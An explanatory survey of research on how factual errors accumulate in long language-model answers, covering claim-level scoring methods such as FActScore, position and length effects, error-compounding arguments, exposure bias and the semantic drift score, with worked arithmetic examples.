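# How factual errors grow and spread in long language-model answers

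## How the accuracy of a long answer is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for biographies, summaries and explanations that can be thousands of words long. These long answers often mix true statements with false ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Research, mostly from 2023 onwards, examines whether false statements gather towards the end of an answer, whether longer answers contain proportionally more of them, and whether an early error leads to later ones. In hallucination snowballing, a model makes a false claim and then supports it with further false claims that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

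### Writing one token at a time

A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It picks one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the lengthened text. As Raschka explains in *autoregressive text generation*, the model's earlier output thereby joins the material from which it predicts the next token. Course notes from Calvin University place GPT, Claude and Gemma in this left-to-right family. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

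P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already generated. If the first twenty tokens contain a wrong birth year, that year is part of the input for every later token.

Ordinary decoding picks each token from the model's probabilities and never deletes any. After a mistake, as Diab (2026) notes in *Reviser*, such a model can only write more text. It may write a correction, but the mistake stays in the context. Exceptions include diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in many steps, and Diab's own system, which writes with insert, move and delete commands. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats the inability to go back as the main structural weakness of left-to-right generation, because an early error may then spread. This mechanism lets an error influence later text,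 but it does not determine how often that happens.

### From an answer to a score

Grading a whole biography as right or wrong is too coarse, because a single wrong date would make the whole biography wrong. Grading each sentence is still too coarse. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed correct and incorrect information. A test of short questions with one answer each avoids this problem, but it can't measure the accuracy of statements that come late in a long answer.

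FActScore therefore scores claims. A claim is a short statement carrying one piece of information, taken from a longer answer so that someone can check it alone (many papers say "atomic fact"). The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Look each claim up in a chosen reference source.
3. Label the claim supported if the source bears it out, and unsupported if not.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

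The result is the answer's factual precision. For an answer y with a set of claims A and a reference source C,

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in A)

and a system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out.

Min and colleagues first used human annotators for this. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into claims, and human annotators revised the results. Other annotators then compared each claim with English Wikipedia, for about $4 per biography. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the definition is still used.

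Precision rests on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the source clearly supports or clearly fails to support each claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally, so a wrong nationality counts no more than a wrong film credit. Precision also ignores whatever the answer leaves out, so an answer with only three safe claims scores 100%. It therefore helps to report the error count (the number of unsupported claims in one answer) beside the percentage.

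Here is an invented answer about an invented botanist: "Marta Velin was a Norwegian botanist, born in 1902. She wrote a guide to the mosses of Svalbard. In 1951 she won the Halvorsen Medal." Suppose the reference source is an encyclopedia article about her.

| | Claim | What the article contains | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Velin was a botanist | The same statement | Supported |
| 2 | Velin was Norwegian | The same statement | Supported |
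| 3 | Velin was born in 1902 | The same statement | Supported |
| 4 | Velin wrote a guide to the mosses of Svalbard | No mention of a book | Unsupported |
| 5 | Velin won the Halvorsen Medal | No mention of a medal | Unsupported |
| 6 | Velin won the Halvorsen Medal in 1951 | No mention of a medal | Unsupported |

Factual precision is 3/6, or 50%, and the error count is three.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

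All of Velin's unsupported claims fall in the second half of the answer. Such a pattern invites conclusions of quite different kinds.

A position effect is a difference in accuracy between early and late claims in the same answer. Min and colleagues found that late claims were less accurate in all three systems they tested.

Another question is whether a long answer is less precise than a short answer to the same request. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked one model for biographies of 100 to 500 words and found a length effect, with lower precision in the longer biographies.

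The last question is whether an error makes later errors in the same answer more likely, which is called error propagation. This is a causal question, so observing that errors come late cannot answer it. The cleanest test compares two versions of an answer that differ only in whether an early error is present.

Length effects, position effects and error propagation can occur separately. If short and long answers both fall from 95% precision at the start to 85% at the end, both average 90%, so there is a position effect but no length effect. A model asked for a long answer might instead include obscure details from the first sentence on, which would lower precision evenly and produce a length effect without a position effect. Errors might also affect only the next claim or two, leaving clusters scattered through the answer but no overall decline. Precision could also decline without propagation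 if a model starts with the facts it recalls most reliably and then has to use ones it recalls poorly. Zhao and colleagues call this last idea facts exhaustion and test it separately from error propagation.

"Late" in an answer can be defined by absolute position, counted in words, sentences or claims from the start, or by relative position, found by dividing each answer into equal parts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided each summary of a document into fifths and compared the last fifth with the average of the first four. If the first four fifths averaged 0.70 and the last scored 0.60, the drop would be 10 points. Their scores measure faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source document, so a true statement that is missing from the document still counts against the summary.

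The choice between relative and absolute position matters because the last fifth of a 100-word answer begins at word 81, and that of a 1,000-word answer at word 801. Relative position treats the two as equivalent, which is a problem if the supposed cause of errors is the amount of text already written. Absolute position distinguishes them, but only long answers have a fortieth sentence, so later positions on a graph include fewer answers, perhaps about different subjects. A fall in accuracy there may reflect which answers were long enough to be included.

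### Programs that do the checking

A verifier is the person or program that labels the claims. Human verification costs $4 a biography, which is too expensive for large studies, so most of them use a program. The automatic version of FActScore finds five passages in the subject's Wikipedia article, gives them to a language model followed by the claim, and asks whether the claim is true or false.

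SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses Google instead. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by replacing "the film" with its title, and discards claims irrelevant to the question. It then runs five searches per claim, and a language model uses the results to decide whether the claim is supported. Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-Level Atomic Fact Evaluation) to combine Wikipedia and Google with fewer searches. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the claim fails, BAFE rewrites it and runs a single Google search. A claim that fails both checks counts as an error.

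To compare the verifiers, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access label 786 claims from 18 model-written biographies, and took the majority vote as correct.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Claims labelled differently, of 786 | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 69.97% | 236 | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | 122 | $0.49 | 28.7 |
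| BAFE | 89.31% | 84 | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's figure is low mainly because the text it checks claims against covers too little. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true and is confirmed by the film's Wikipedia page, but not by Flaherty's, the only page FActScore checked. SAFE made other kinds of errors. For example, it rejected the true claim that *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations after its searches kept returning a snippet about 50 nominations of all kinds. BAFE did best, though its own designers ran the test on only 18 answers, and it still mislabelled about one claim in nine.

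The human labels also vary between annotators. In Min and colleagues' study of biographies, which are an easy case, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. For claims about current news, *NewsBench* (2026) reports agreement among experts of only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So in some cases where a verifier and a person disagree, neither is wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) traces much of the disagreement that remains with good verifiers to noisy labels and ambiguous claims.

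### How the measurements can mislead

A verifier that errs at a constant rate does limited harm to comparisons. Let p be the true share of correct claims, a the share of correct claims that the verifier accepts, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. Measured precision is then

m = b + (a − b)p

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.15, a real gap of 10 points between early and late claims appears as a gap of 8 points in the measurements.

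If the verifier's error rate changes along the answer, measured precision can change even when the model's accuracy doesn't. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which any source covers, and to reach obscure details later. Suppose 90% of claims are true throughout, but the verifier accepts 95% of true claims early on and only 85% late, because its source omits more of the later ones. Measured precision then falls from 87% to 78%. Velin's moss guide could be an example. If the book exists but the article leaves it out, claim 4 is true but still counts as an error.

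Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and found that only three were true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a much bigger effect when they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that answered at length, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Some of this drop probably came from poor retrieval, because their program matched claims against 25-word windows of the article, whereas Min's annotators could read the page.

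Verifiers also misinterpret the evidence they find. Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, a program that extracts only checkable claims and looks them up on the web. On claims where two human annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Other set-ups tend to be too lenient. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), the automatic labels missed about a third of the unsupported claims.

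Absolute scores depend heavily on the models used to measure them. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with openly available models. With Olmo, one of these models, InstructGPT scored 67.1%, whereas human raters had given it 42.5%. With a better-matched pair of models, GPT-4 scored 50.1% instead of 73.1%, but the ten systems compared ranked in the same order as with the original ChatGPT-based verifier. Differences between systems measured with the same verifier are therefore more trustworthy than absolute scores or comparisons of percentages from different studies.

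Splitting an answer into claims adds noise, so an error count means little without knowing the method that produced it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the same text can receive different FActScores depending on how finely it is split. A splitter can also drop claims or add ones that the text never made. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports totals of 12,533 claims from one method and 29,036 from another. Amatya and colleagues ran the same splitter twice and got identical lists for fewer than half of the answers. They also found near-duplicate claims that each earned separate credit, such as two versions of the claim that someone was a community leader.

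The biggest problem for measuring how errors spread is that several claims from one sentence can share one mistake. Velin's medal produced two unsupported claims, but the model made only one mistake, which was giving her the medal. Min and colleagues' data contain a real case, a sentence listing television shows in which Ylona Garcia had appeared. It yielded eight claims, and two of the appearances were unsupported. For each of those two, the annotators marked the accompanying claim, that the programme is a TV show, as "irrelevant" because it elaborated on something unsupported. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so each wrong appearance counted as two claims against the answer. About 14% of InstructGPT's claims were labelled irrelevant, mostly for this reason.

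A simple count of how often one unsupported claim follows another will make it look as if earlier errors caused later ones, even when they did not. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by altering one sentence and scoring only the sentences after it.

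## The arithmetic and theory of how errors grow with length

A long answer would contain more errors than a short one even if the model were equally accurate throughout. How many more depends on how the errors arise. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the verifier makes no mistakes, so every unsupported claim is false.

### Constant and rising error rates

Let e be the chance that a claim is false. If e is the same for every claim, an answer with n claims contains ne errors on average, and its expected precision is 1 − e at any length. If the claims are also independent, so that one false claim doesn't change the chances for the others, then

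P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The average count doesn't require independence, because averages add up whether or not the errors are linked.

Now suppose the error rate rises by a fixed amount g from each claim to the next. The expected number of errors becomes

ne + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the length, so the count grows faster than the answer does. The figures below are for an answer with 40 independent claims.

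| Error rate | Expected errors | Expected precision | Chance of no errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% throughout | 2 | 95% | 12.9% |
| Rising evenly from 5% to 20% | 5 | 87.5% | 0.46% |
| 12.5% throughout | 5 | 87.5% | 0.48% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so researchers can't tell from the error count or the share of error-free answers whether errors come late. They have to look at accuracy position by position. The timing still affects how many errors a shorter answer would avoid. With the rising rate, the first 20 claims contain 1.7 errors on average and the last 20 contain 3.3, so stopping halfway would avoid about two thirds of the errors, compared with half at the flat rate.

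The effect of doubling an answer's length depends on whether the error rate rises with a claim's absolute or relative position. If the rate keeps rising by the same amount per claim, an 80-claim answer has about 16 errors, and its last claim has a 35% chance of being false. If the rate rises from 5% to 20% over the course of every answer, whatever its length, the 80-claim answer has 10 errors and precision stays at 87.5%.

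### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun made the formula (1 − e)ⁿ famous in a debate at New York University in March 2023, applying it to tokens instead of claims. All possible answers form a tree, and only some of its branches are correct answers. If e is the chance that any given token leaves those branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun concluded that left-to-right models are "doomed" without a major redesign. In posts after the debate, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

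Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculated that with a 1% error rate per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700 tokens, roughly the length of a 500-word biography.

The same formula can also give the length that a model reaches at a chosen success rate. Let p = 1 − e be the accuracy of a single step, and let s be the success rate required. Setting pᴴ = s and solving for the length H gives

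H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For an even chance of no errors (s = 0.5), H is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. When accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. A defender of LeCun in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* found this discouraging because it is a small gain for such a huge achievement. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like a tiny improvement on a test of short tasks, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The paper assumes constant accuracy and no self-correction only to illustrate the point, and in its own experiments step accuracy fell as the task went on.

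### Replies to the argument

The algebra is correct, so critics have gone after the assumptions. One is that every token is equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few "key" ones, such as those that state a fact, and a majority that grammar and context make easy to predict. If k of the n tokens are key,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

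and the second error rate is close to zero. With a 1% error rate on every one of 1,000 tokens, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.004%. If only 90 of them carry that risk, it is 40%. But this only slows the decay unless k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, and may even stop growing, but they haven't measured it. The main figure they cite is that about 9% of tokens are key, and if that share holds at every length, the decay is still exponential. Biographies are a hard case for their suggestion, because each new claim needs at least one new name, date or other fact.

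Independence is another target. LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes. The argument can survive without it. Let hᵢ be the chance that claim i is false when all the claims before it are true. Then, however the errors are linked,

P(no errors) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

If the h values stay above some fixed level, the chance of an error-free answer still shrinks exponentially. But if errors are linked, that chance can be much larger than the average error rate suggests. Suppose half of a model's answers are about familiar subjects, with 15% of claims false, and half are about obscure subjects, with 59% false. The average error rate is 37%, and ten independent claims at that rate would all be true only 1% of the time. Yet almost 10% of this model's ten-claim answers have no errors, and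 nearly all of those are on familiar subjects.

The formula with h also implies that error propagation can't change the chance of an error-free answer, because propagation only adds errors to answers that already have one.

Models can also correct themselves. A commenter in the *Contra LeCun* discussion pointed out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as well as rise. Miranda proposes a two-state mathematical model, in which an answer is either on track or off track and has some chance of recovery at each step, and suggests testing whether it fits success rates at different lengths better than (1 − e)ⁿ does. Miranda mainly has in mind systems with a strict external checker, such as the proof-checking language Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the language model can try again.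 A language model writing a biography from memory has no such checker, but it may still catch a mistake during thinking, the reasoning text that some models write before the visible answer, and keep the false claim out of the answer.

For factual writing, though, the most important reply is that one false claim needn't ruin an answer. A single wrong step can invalidate a proof or a long sum, but a biography with 38 true claims out of 40 is still useful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines success as producing an output within a chosen tolerance of a reference answer. Suppose readers accept an answer if at most 10% of its claims are false. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, a 40-claim answer passes about 95% of the time and a 400-claim answer more than 99.9% of the time, because the share of false claims in a longer answer tends to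 be closer to the average. Under LeCun's standard, which requires every claim to be true, the same 400-claim answer has about a one in a billion chance of success. The exponential formula can therefore be right about perfect answers even if the share of true claims doesn't fall as answers get longer.

### Training on human text, running on its own

Research on exposure bias deals with the possibility that one error causes another, which LeCun's formula doesn't require. Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a model is trained and how it is used. In the main stage of training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the real tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the model writes an answer, it continues its own text. If that text contains a kind of mistake that rarely appears in the training data, the model has had little practice continuing from it and may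 make another mistake.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) examined arithmetic problems in which the last digit of the answer can be worked out without the other digits. Models still got the last digit right more often, and with more confidence, when the digits before it were correct than when they were wrong.

The mathematics comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked with video games, including a racing game. A program that copies a good driver has few examples of driving near the edge of the track, so a small drift can lead to a larger one. They showed that if the program errs with probability e in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over n steps can exceed the expert's by as much as n²e.

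*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case the program never recovers, and all n − t + 1 steps from there on are wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

ne + (n − 1)e(1 − e) + (n − 2)e(1 − e)² + … + e(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹

When e is very small, this is about e × n(n + 1)/2. With e = 0.1%, it gives 0.8 wrong steps out of 40 and 3.2 out of 80, so doubling the length about quadruples the number of wrong steps. With e = 5%, it gives 23 wrong steps out of 40, compared with 2 if errors didn't cause later errors. Growth then has to slow down, because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the total number of steps.

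Growth with the square of the length is an upper limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that the extra loss over n steps is at most u × n × e if the program errs at rate e in the situations its own actions lead to and each error adds at most u to the later loss. If an expert taking over after a mistake could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to length. Factual writing often allows such a recovery. A model that gets a botanist's birth year wrong can still name the right country in the next sentence, but it may have more trouble giving the botanist's age at graduation, which depends on the birth year.

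In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues applied this theory to language models. They showed that teacher forcing is mathematically a form of imitation learning, which puts the accumulated error between ne and n²e. To measure the error, they had the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens to a maximum of 512. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia stood in for the ideal writer. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When GPT-2 always chose its most likely next token, the total was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation. When it sampled from its own probabilities, the total was 39% higher.

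These results come from a small, old model, and the experiment measured error as the gap between two models' probabilities for the next token. By that measure, a repetitive but true sentence could score badly and a fluent falsehood could score well, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of false claims grows with the square of length.

Later theory also weakened the case for quadratic growth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the measure that this stage of language-model training minimises. They proved that, for a given number of training examples, total error grows only in proportion to length under three conditions: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Human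 writers don't meet the first condition, because they can continue the same text with many different sentences. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, but that growth is linear under a condition much like being able to recover from mistakes. In their simplified experiments with text generation, performance depended little on length.

Exposure bias can also be addressed directly, by letting the learner make mistakes and training it on what to do next. In DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner has reached by itself. LeCun's defender in the *Contra LeCun* discussion doubted that anyone could write enough corrections to do this for language. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such corrections, because it rewards or penalises text the model has written itself. Developers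 now use it widely, so a theory of pure imitation describes only part of how current chatbots learn.

### When an error affects only the next claim

The worst case in imitation learning is that one error ruins everything after it. A milder assumption is that an error affects only the next claim. Let a be the chance that a claim is false after a true claim, and b the chance that it is false after a false one. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If rₜ is the chance that claim t is false, then

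rₜ₊₁ = a(1 − rₜ) + b rₜ = a + (b − a)rₜ

The rate stops changing when rₜ₊₁ equals rₜ, which happens at

r* = a ÷ (1 − b + a)

With each claim, the gap between the error rate and this long-run rate is multiplied by b − a. Once the rate has settled, the correlation between neighbouring claims is b − a, and between claims k places apart it is (b − a)ᵏ. If b = a, errors are independent. If b = 1, the first error makes every later claim false, which is the worst case that gives the quadratic bound.

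*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured a = 0.29 and b = 0.50 for the model Qwen3-8B in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. These values give a long-run rate of 0.29/0.79, or 36.7%. If the first claim has a 29% chance of being false, the second has a 35.1% chance, the third 36.4% and the fourth 36.6%. The rise is nearly over after three claims because the gap to the long-run rate shrinks to 21% of its previous size with each claim.

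Over 40 claims, this link adds about three errors, for a total of 14.6 instead of 11.6. But the error rate hardly changes with position, averaging 36.2% in the first half and 36.7% in the second. Chakrabarti found that the error rate rises in a roughly straight line all the way through an answer. A link between neighbouring claims with these values can't produce that pattern. For a slow rise, b − a would have to be close to 1. If it were 0.95, the gap between the error rate and its long-run value would take about 14 claims to halve, but false claims would come in unbroken runs averaging at least 20.

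A gap between a and b also doesn't prove that errors cause errors. In the earlier example, 15% of claims about familiar subjects and 59% of claims about obscure ones were false, but whether a claim was false didn't depend on the other claims in the same answer. When the two kinds of answer are pooled, a claim is false 29% of the time after a true claim and 50% after a false one, the same values that Chakrabarti measured. This gap appears because a false claim is a sign that the subject is probably obscure. Leaving out answers that are entirely true or entirely false, as Chakrabarti did, would barely change these figures, because most long answers about either kind of subject contain both true and false claims.

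Some other process has to be at work if accuracy keeps falling through a long answer. One possibility is that a itself rises because the model turns to facts it knows less well, as in facts exhaustion. Another is that errors go on having an effect long after the next claim. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this kind, in which every earlier error adds the same amount c to the current error rate. Starting from a rate of e, the average rate at step t is then

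e(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

The paper offers this as a rough approximation and doesn't fit c to data. If e is 5% and each earlier error adds 3.6 percentage points, the average error rate reaches 20% at the 40th claim, as in the example with an evenly rising rate.

The two explanations lead to different shares of error-free answers. If the facts get harder, the error rate rises in every answer, and only 0.46% of 40-claim answers contain no errors. If earlier errors cause the whole rise, the error rate stays at 5% in an answer until its first error, so 12.9% of answers contain no errors and the rest contain about five each. A mixture of easy and hard subjects would also produce extra error-free answers, so the comparison is informative only among answers on subjects of similar difficulty.

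## Accuracy by position in biographies written from memory

Researchers can measure a position effect without an experiment by labeling the claims in finished answers and comparing the accuracy of early and late ones. Most have used biographies, which contain many checkable claims, and have usually found that late claims are less accurate. The best-known studies, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that are now outdated, but later work still relies on the studies' methods.

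### The first measurements

In 2023 Min and colleagues plotted precision against relative position in the biographies their annotators had labelled. Later parts were clearly less precise for all three systems. The researchers thought this was likely because biographies tend to open with facts that training texts mention often, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors may propagate.

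In the same data, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training texts to 16% for those mentioned least often. This suggests that the first reason could account for a lot. If obscure facts about a famous person are similar to facts about an obscure person, a biography could become much less precise as it moves on to obscure details, even if earlier errors didn't cause later ones.

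This explanation fits PerplexityAI less well, because it searched the web and didn't have to rely on memory. Its precision still fell with position and was about half as high for rare people as for well-known ones. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. In a third of them, a wrong word or number contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. For example, PerplexityAI listed the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. But about a sixth of the 30 were subjective statements, often copied from a source, and a tenth were annotators' mistakes.

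PerplexityAI also copied search results that had nothing to do with the question. Annotators marked about one in six of its claims as irrelevant, and irrelevant claims lower precision even when they are true. If a system ran out of useful search results and filled the end of a biography with irrelevant ones, its precision would fall toward the end even if every claim were true.

*Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used the same human labels for ChatGPT and PerplexityAI but counted irrelevant claims separately from unsupported ones. Unsupported claims still became more common in later sentences, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

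### Stronger models, with and without retrieval

Tu and colleagues then extended the measurement to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and two Mistral models. They asked each model for biographies of 500 people, removed the refusals, and scored 100 of the remaining biographies per model with a version of the automatic FActScore. Precision was generally highest at the start of a biography and lower later.

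The precision of the two Mistral models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, by contrast, hardly changed with position, but the number of unsupported claims rose considerably towards the end. Tu and colleagues took this as a sign that long answers are difficult and that precision alone can hide the problem. But if the error rate stays level while the number of errors rises, the later parts must contain more claims, including more true ones. Any one claim there would be about as trustworthy as a claim from the beginning.

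Part of the rise could come from how Tu and colleagues grouped the sentences. They gave sentence i of n the position i/n and sorted the positions into fifths. In a biography of eight sentences, the first sentence is at 12.5% and the second at 25%, so the first fifth contains one sentence. The last fifth contains two, at 87.5% and 100%. In general, the last fifth never has fewer sentences than the first and often has one more. If the reported counts are totals for each fifth, they will tend to rise even when every sentence is equally accurate.

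Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus gave no usable biography for 42% of the people and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30%, compared with 5% for Mistral Large and 0.4% for Mixtral. If a model refuses to write about obscure people, most of its remaining biographies start out accurate, while a model that writes about everybody produces many that go wrong in the first sentence, after which precision can't fall much further. The flat curves of the Mistral models may therefore reflect who their biographies were about, rather than an ability to stay accurate for longer.

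Tu and colleagues also tried retrieval, finding Wikipedia passages about each person and adding them to the input of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models made far fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end of the answer. Tu and colleagues thought error propagation was the likely cause of the rise, though they didn't test this.

One of their own examples suggests another cause. Gemini 1.5 Pro received passages on the journalist Jessie Mae Brown Beavers and began with her dates, birthplace and degree, all taken from the passages. It ended with a claim the passages didn't support, that her legacy continues to inspire journalists and advocates. Chatbots often put praise of this kind at the end of a biography, but it would be unsupported wherever it appeared.

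### Asking a model about its own claims

To test whether a model's knowledge is weaker for claims late in its answer, Tu and colleagues turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer and asked the same model whether that answer was true. Their Self-Known score is the share of supported claims that the model marked correct, and their Self-Unknown score is the share of unsupported claims that it marked incorrect.

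ChatGPT accepted many supported claims when its only options were "true" and "false", but no longer accepted them when "none of the above" was added. It changed its judgement more often for claims from later in the biography. The rest of the biography wasn't in the prompt, so earlier errors couldn't have affected these judgements. ChatGPT seems to have been less sure of its late claims even when they were true, as facts exhaustion predicts.

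Another possible reading is that questions made from late claims are vaguer. For example, "When did the album come out?" is hard to answer without knowing whose album it is. Tu and colleagues introduced the extra option partly to deal with such questions. The newer models' scores also changed less with position than ChatGPT's did.

Tu and colleagues connected the two scores to precision with a formula. It assumes that the share of claims a model judges correct equals the share that are correct. If s is precision, K the Self-Known score and U the Self-Unknown score, then

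s = Ks + (1 − U)(1 − s), which gives s = (1 − U) ÷ (2 − U − K)

The formula's estimates closely followed ChatGPT's human-labelled precision from one position to the next, but the formula doesn't explain why precision declined. With K at 80%, raising U from 60% to 80% lowers the predicted precision from 67% to 50%, even though the model now recognises more of its false claims. This happens because the assumption implies that a model that rejects more claims has more false ones.

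### The semantic drift score

Average precision could decline gradually because every biography gets a little worse as it goes on, or because each one switches abruptly from true claims to false ones at a different point. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, called the second pattern semantic drift and proposed a score for it. They then used their findings to test whether stopping a model early improves accuracy.

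The score is calculated by trying every way of cutting a text into a left part and a right part. For a text with N claims, cut after claim k,

score = the maximum over k of ½ × (supported claims on the left ÷ k + unsupported claims on the right ÷ (N − k))

The drift point is the cut with the highest value. In Spataru and colleagues' example, it comes after the eighth claim. Before it, 0.88 of the claims are supported, and after it, 0.78 are unsupported. The score is the average of the two, 0.83. A text whose supported claims all come before its unsupported ones scores 1.

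The same score can be written in terms of precision. If Lₖ is precision to the left of the cut and Rₖ is precision to the right,

score = ½ + ½ × the maximum of (Lₖ − Rₖ)

In the example, precision falls 66 points, from 88% to 22%, so the score is 0.5 plus half of 0.66, or 0.83. By the same formula, an average score of 0.78 means precision drops by an average of 56 points at the best cut.

That was the average for LLaMA2-70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, over 500 biographies. After Spataru and colleagues removed the texts that were entirely right or entirely wrong, it was 0.80. For 37% of the texts, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims. Fewer than 7% of the texts had ten correct claims before the first error. Other models had similar scores, despite large differences in precision:

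| Model | Factual precision | Average drift score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 24.6% | 0.77 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.8% | 0.76 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 39.4% | 0.77 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 44.6% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | 0.78 |

Spataru and colleagues also read some high-scoring texts and found at least three kinds of drift. In one, LLaMA2-70B correctly described Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former flight attendant, then got stuck in a loop and called her a former actress, model, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. In another, the model gave a correct profession and invented the rest of the career. In the third, subtler kind, a mostly good biography of the actor Matthew Perry ended by saying he joined the Sigma Chi fraternity at the University of Southern California. Perry had only intended to enrol there, and the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page.

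A single score can't distinguish these two failures, though they are quite different. The loop looks like an effect of the text already written, since each false title resembles the one before it. In the error about Perry's fraternity, the model seems to have run short of facts about him and used one about somebody close to him.

### What a random order would score

A text with no separation between true and false claims scores above 0.5 on average, because the score uses the best of many possible cuts for each text. Spataru and colleagues expected a score of about 0.5, which would be right if the cut were fixed in advance, since the average difference in precision between the two sides would then be zero.

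A text with two true claims (T) and two false ones (F) shows the effect. The claims can appear in six orders, and in each order the text can be cut after the first, second or third claim.

| Order | Best cut | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTFF | After claim 2 | 1.00 |
| TFTF | After claim 1 or 3 | 0.83 |
| TFFT | After claim 1 | 0.83 |
| FTTF | After claim 3 | 0.83 |
| FTFT | After claim 2 | 0.50 |
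| FFTT | After claim 1 or 3 | 0.17 |

If all six orders are equally likely, the average is 0.69. The order TFFT scores 0.83 although it ends with a true claim.

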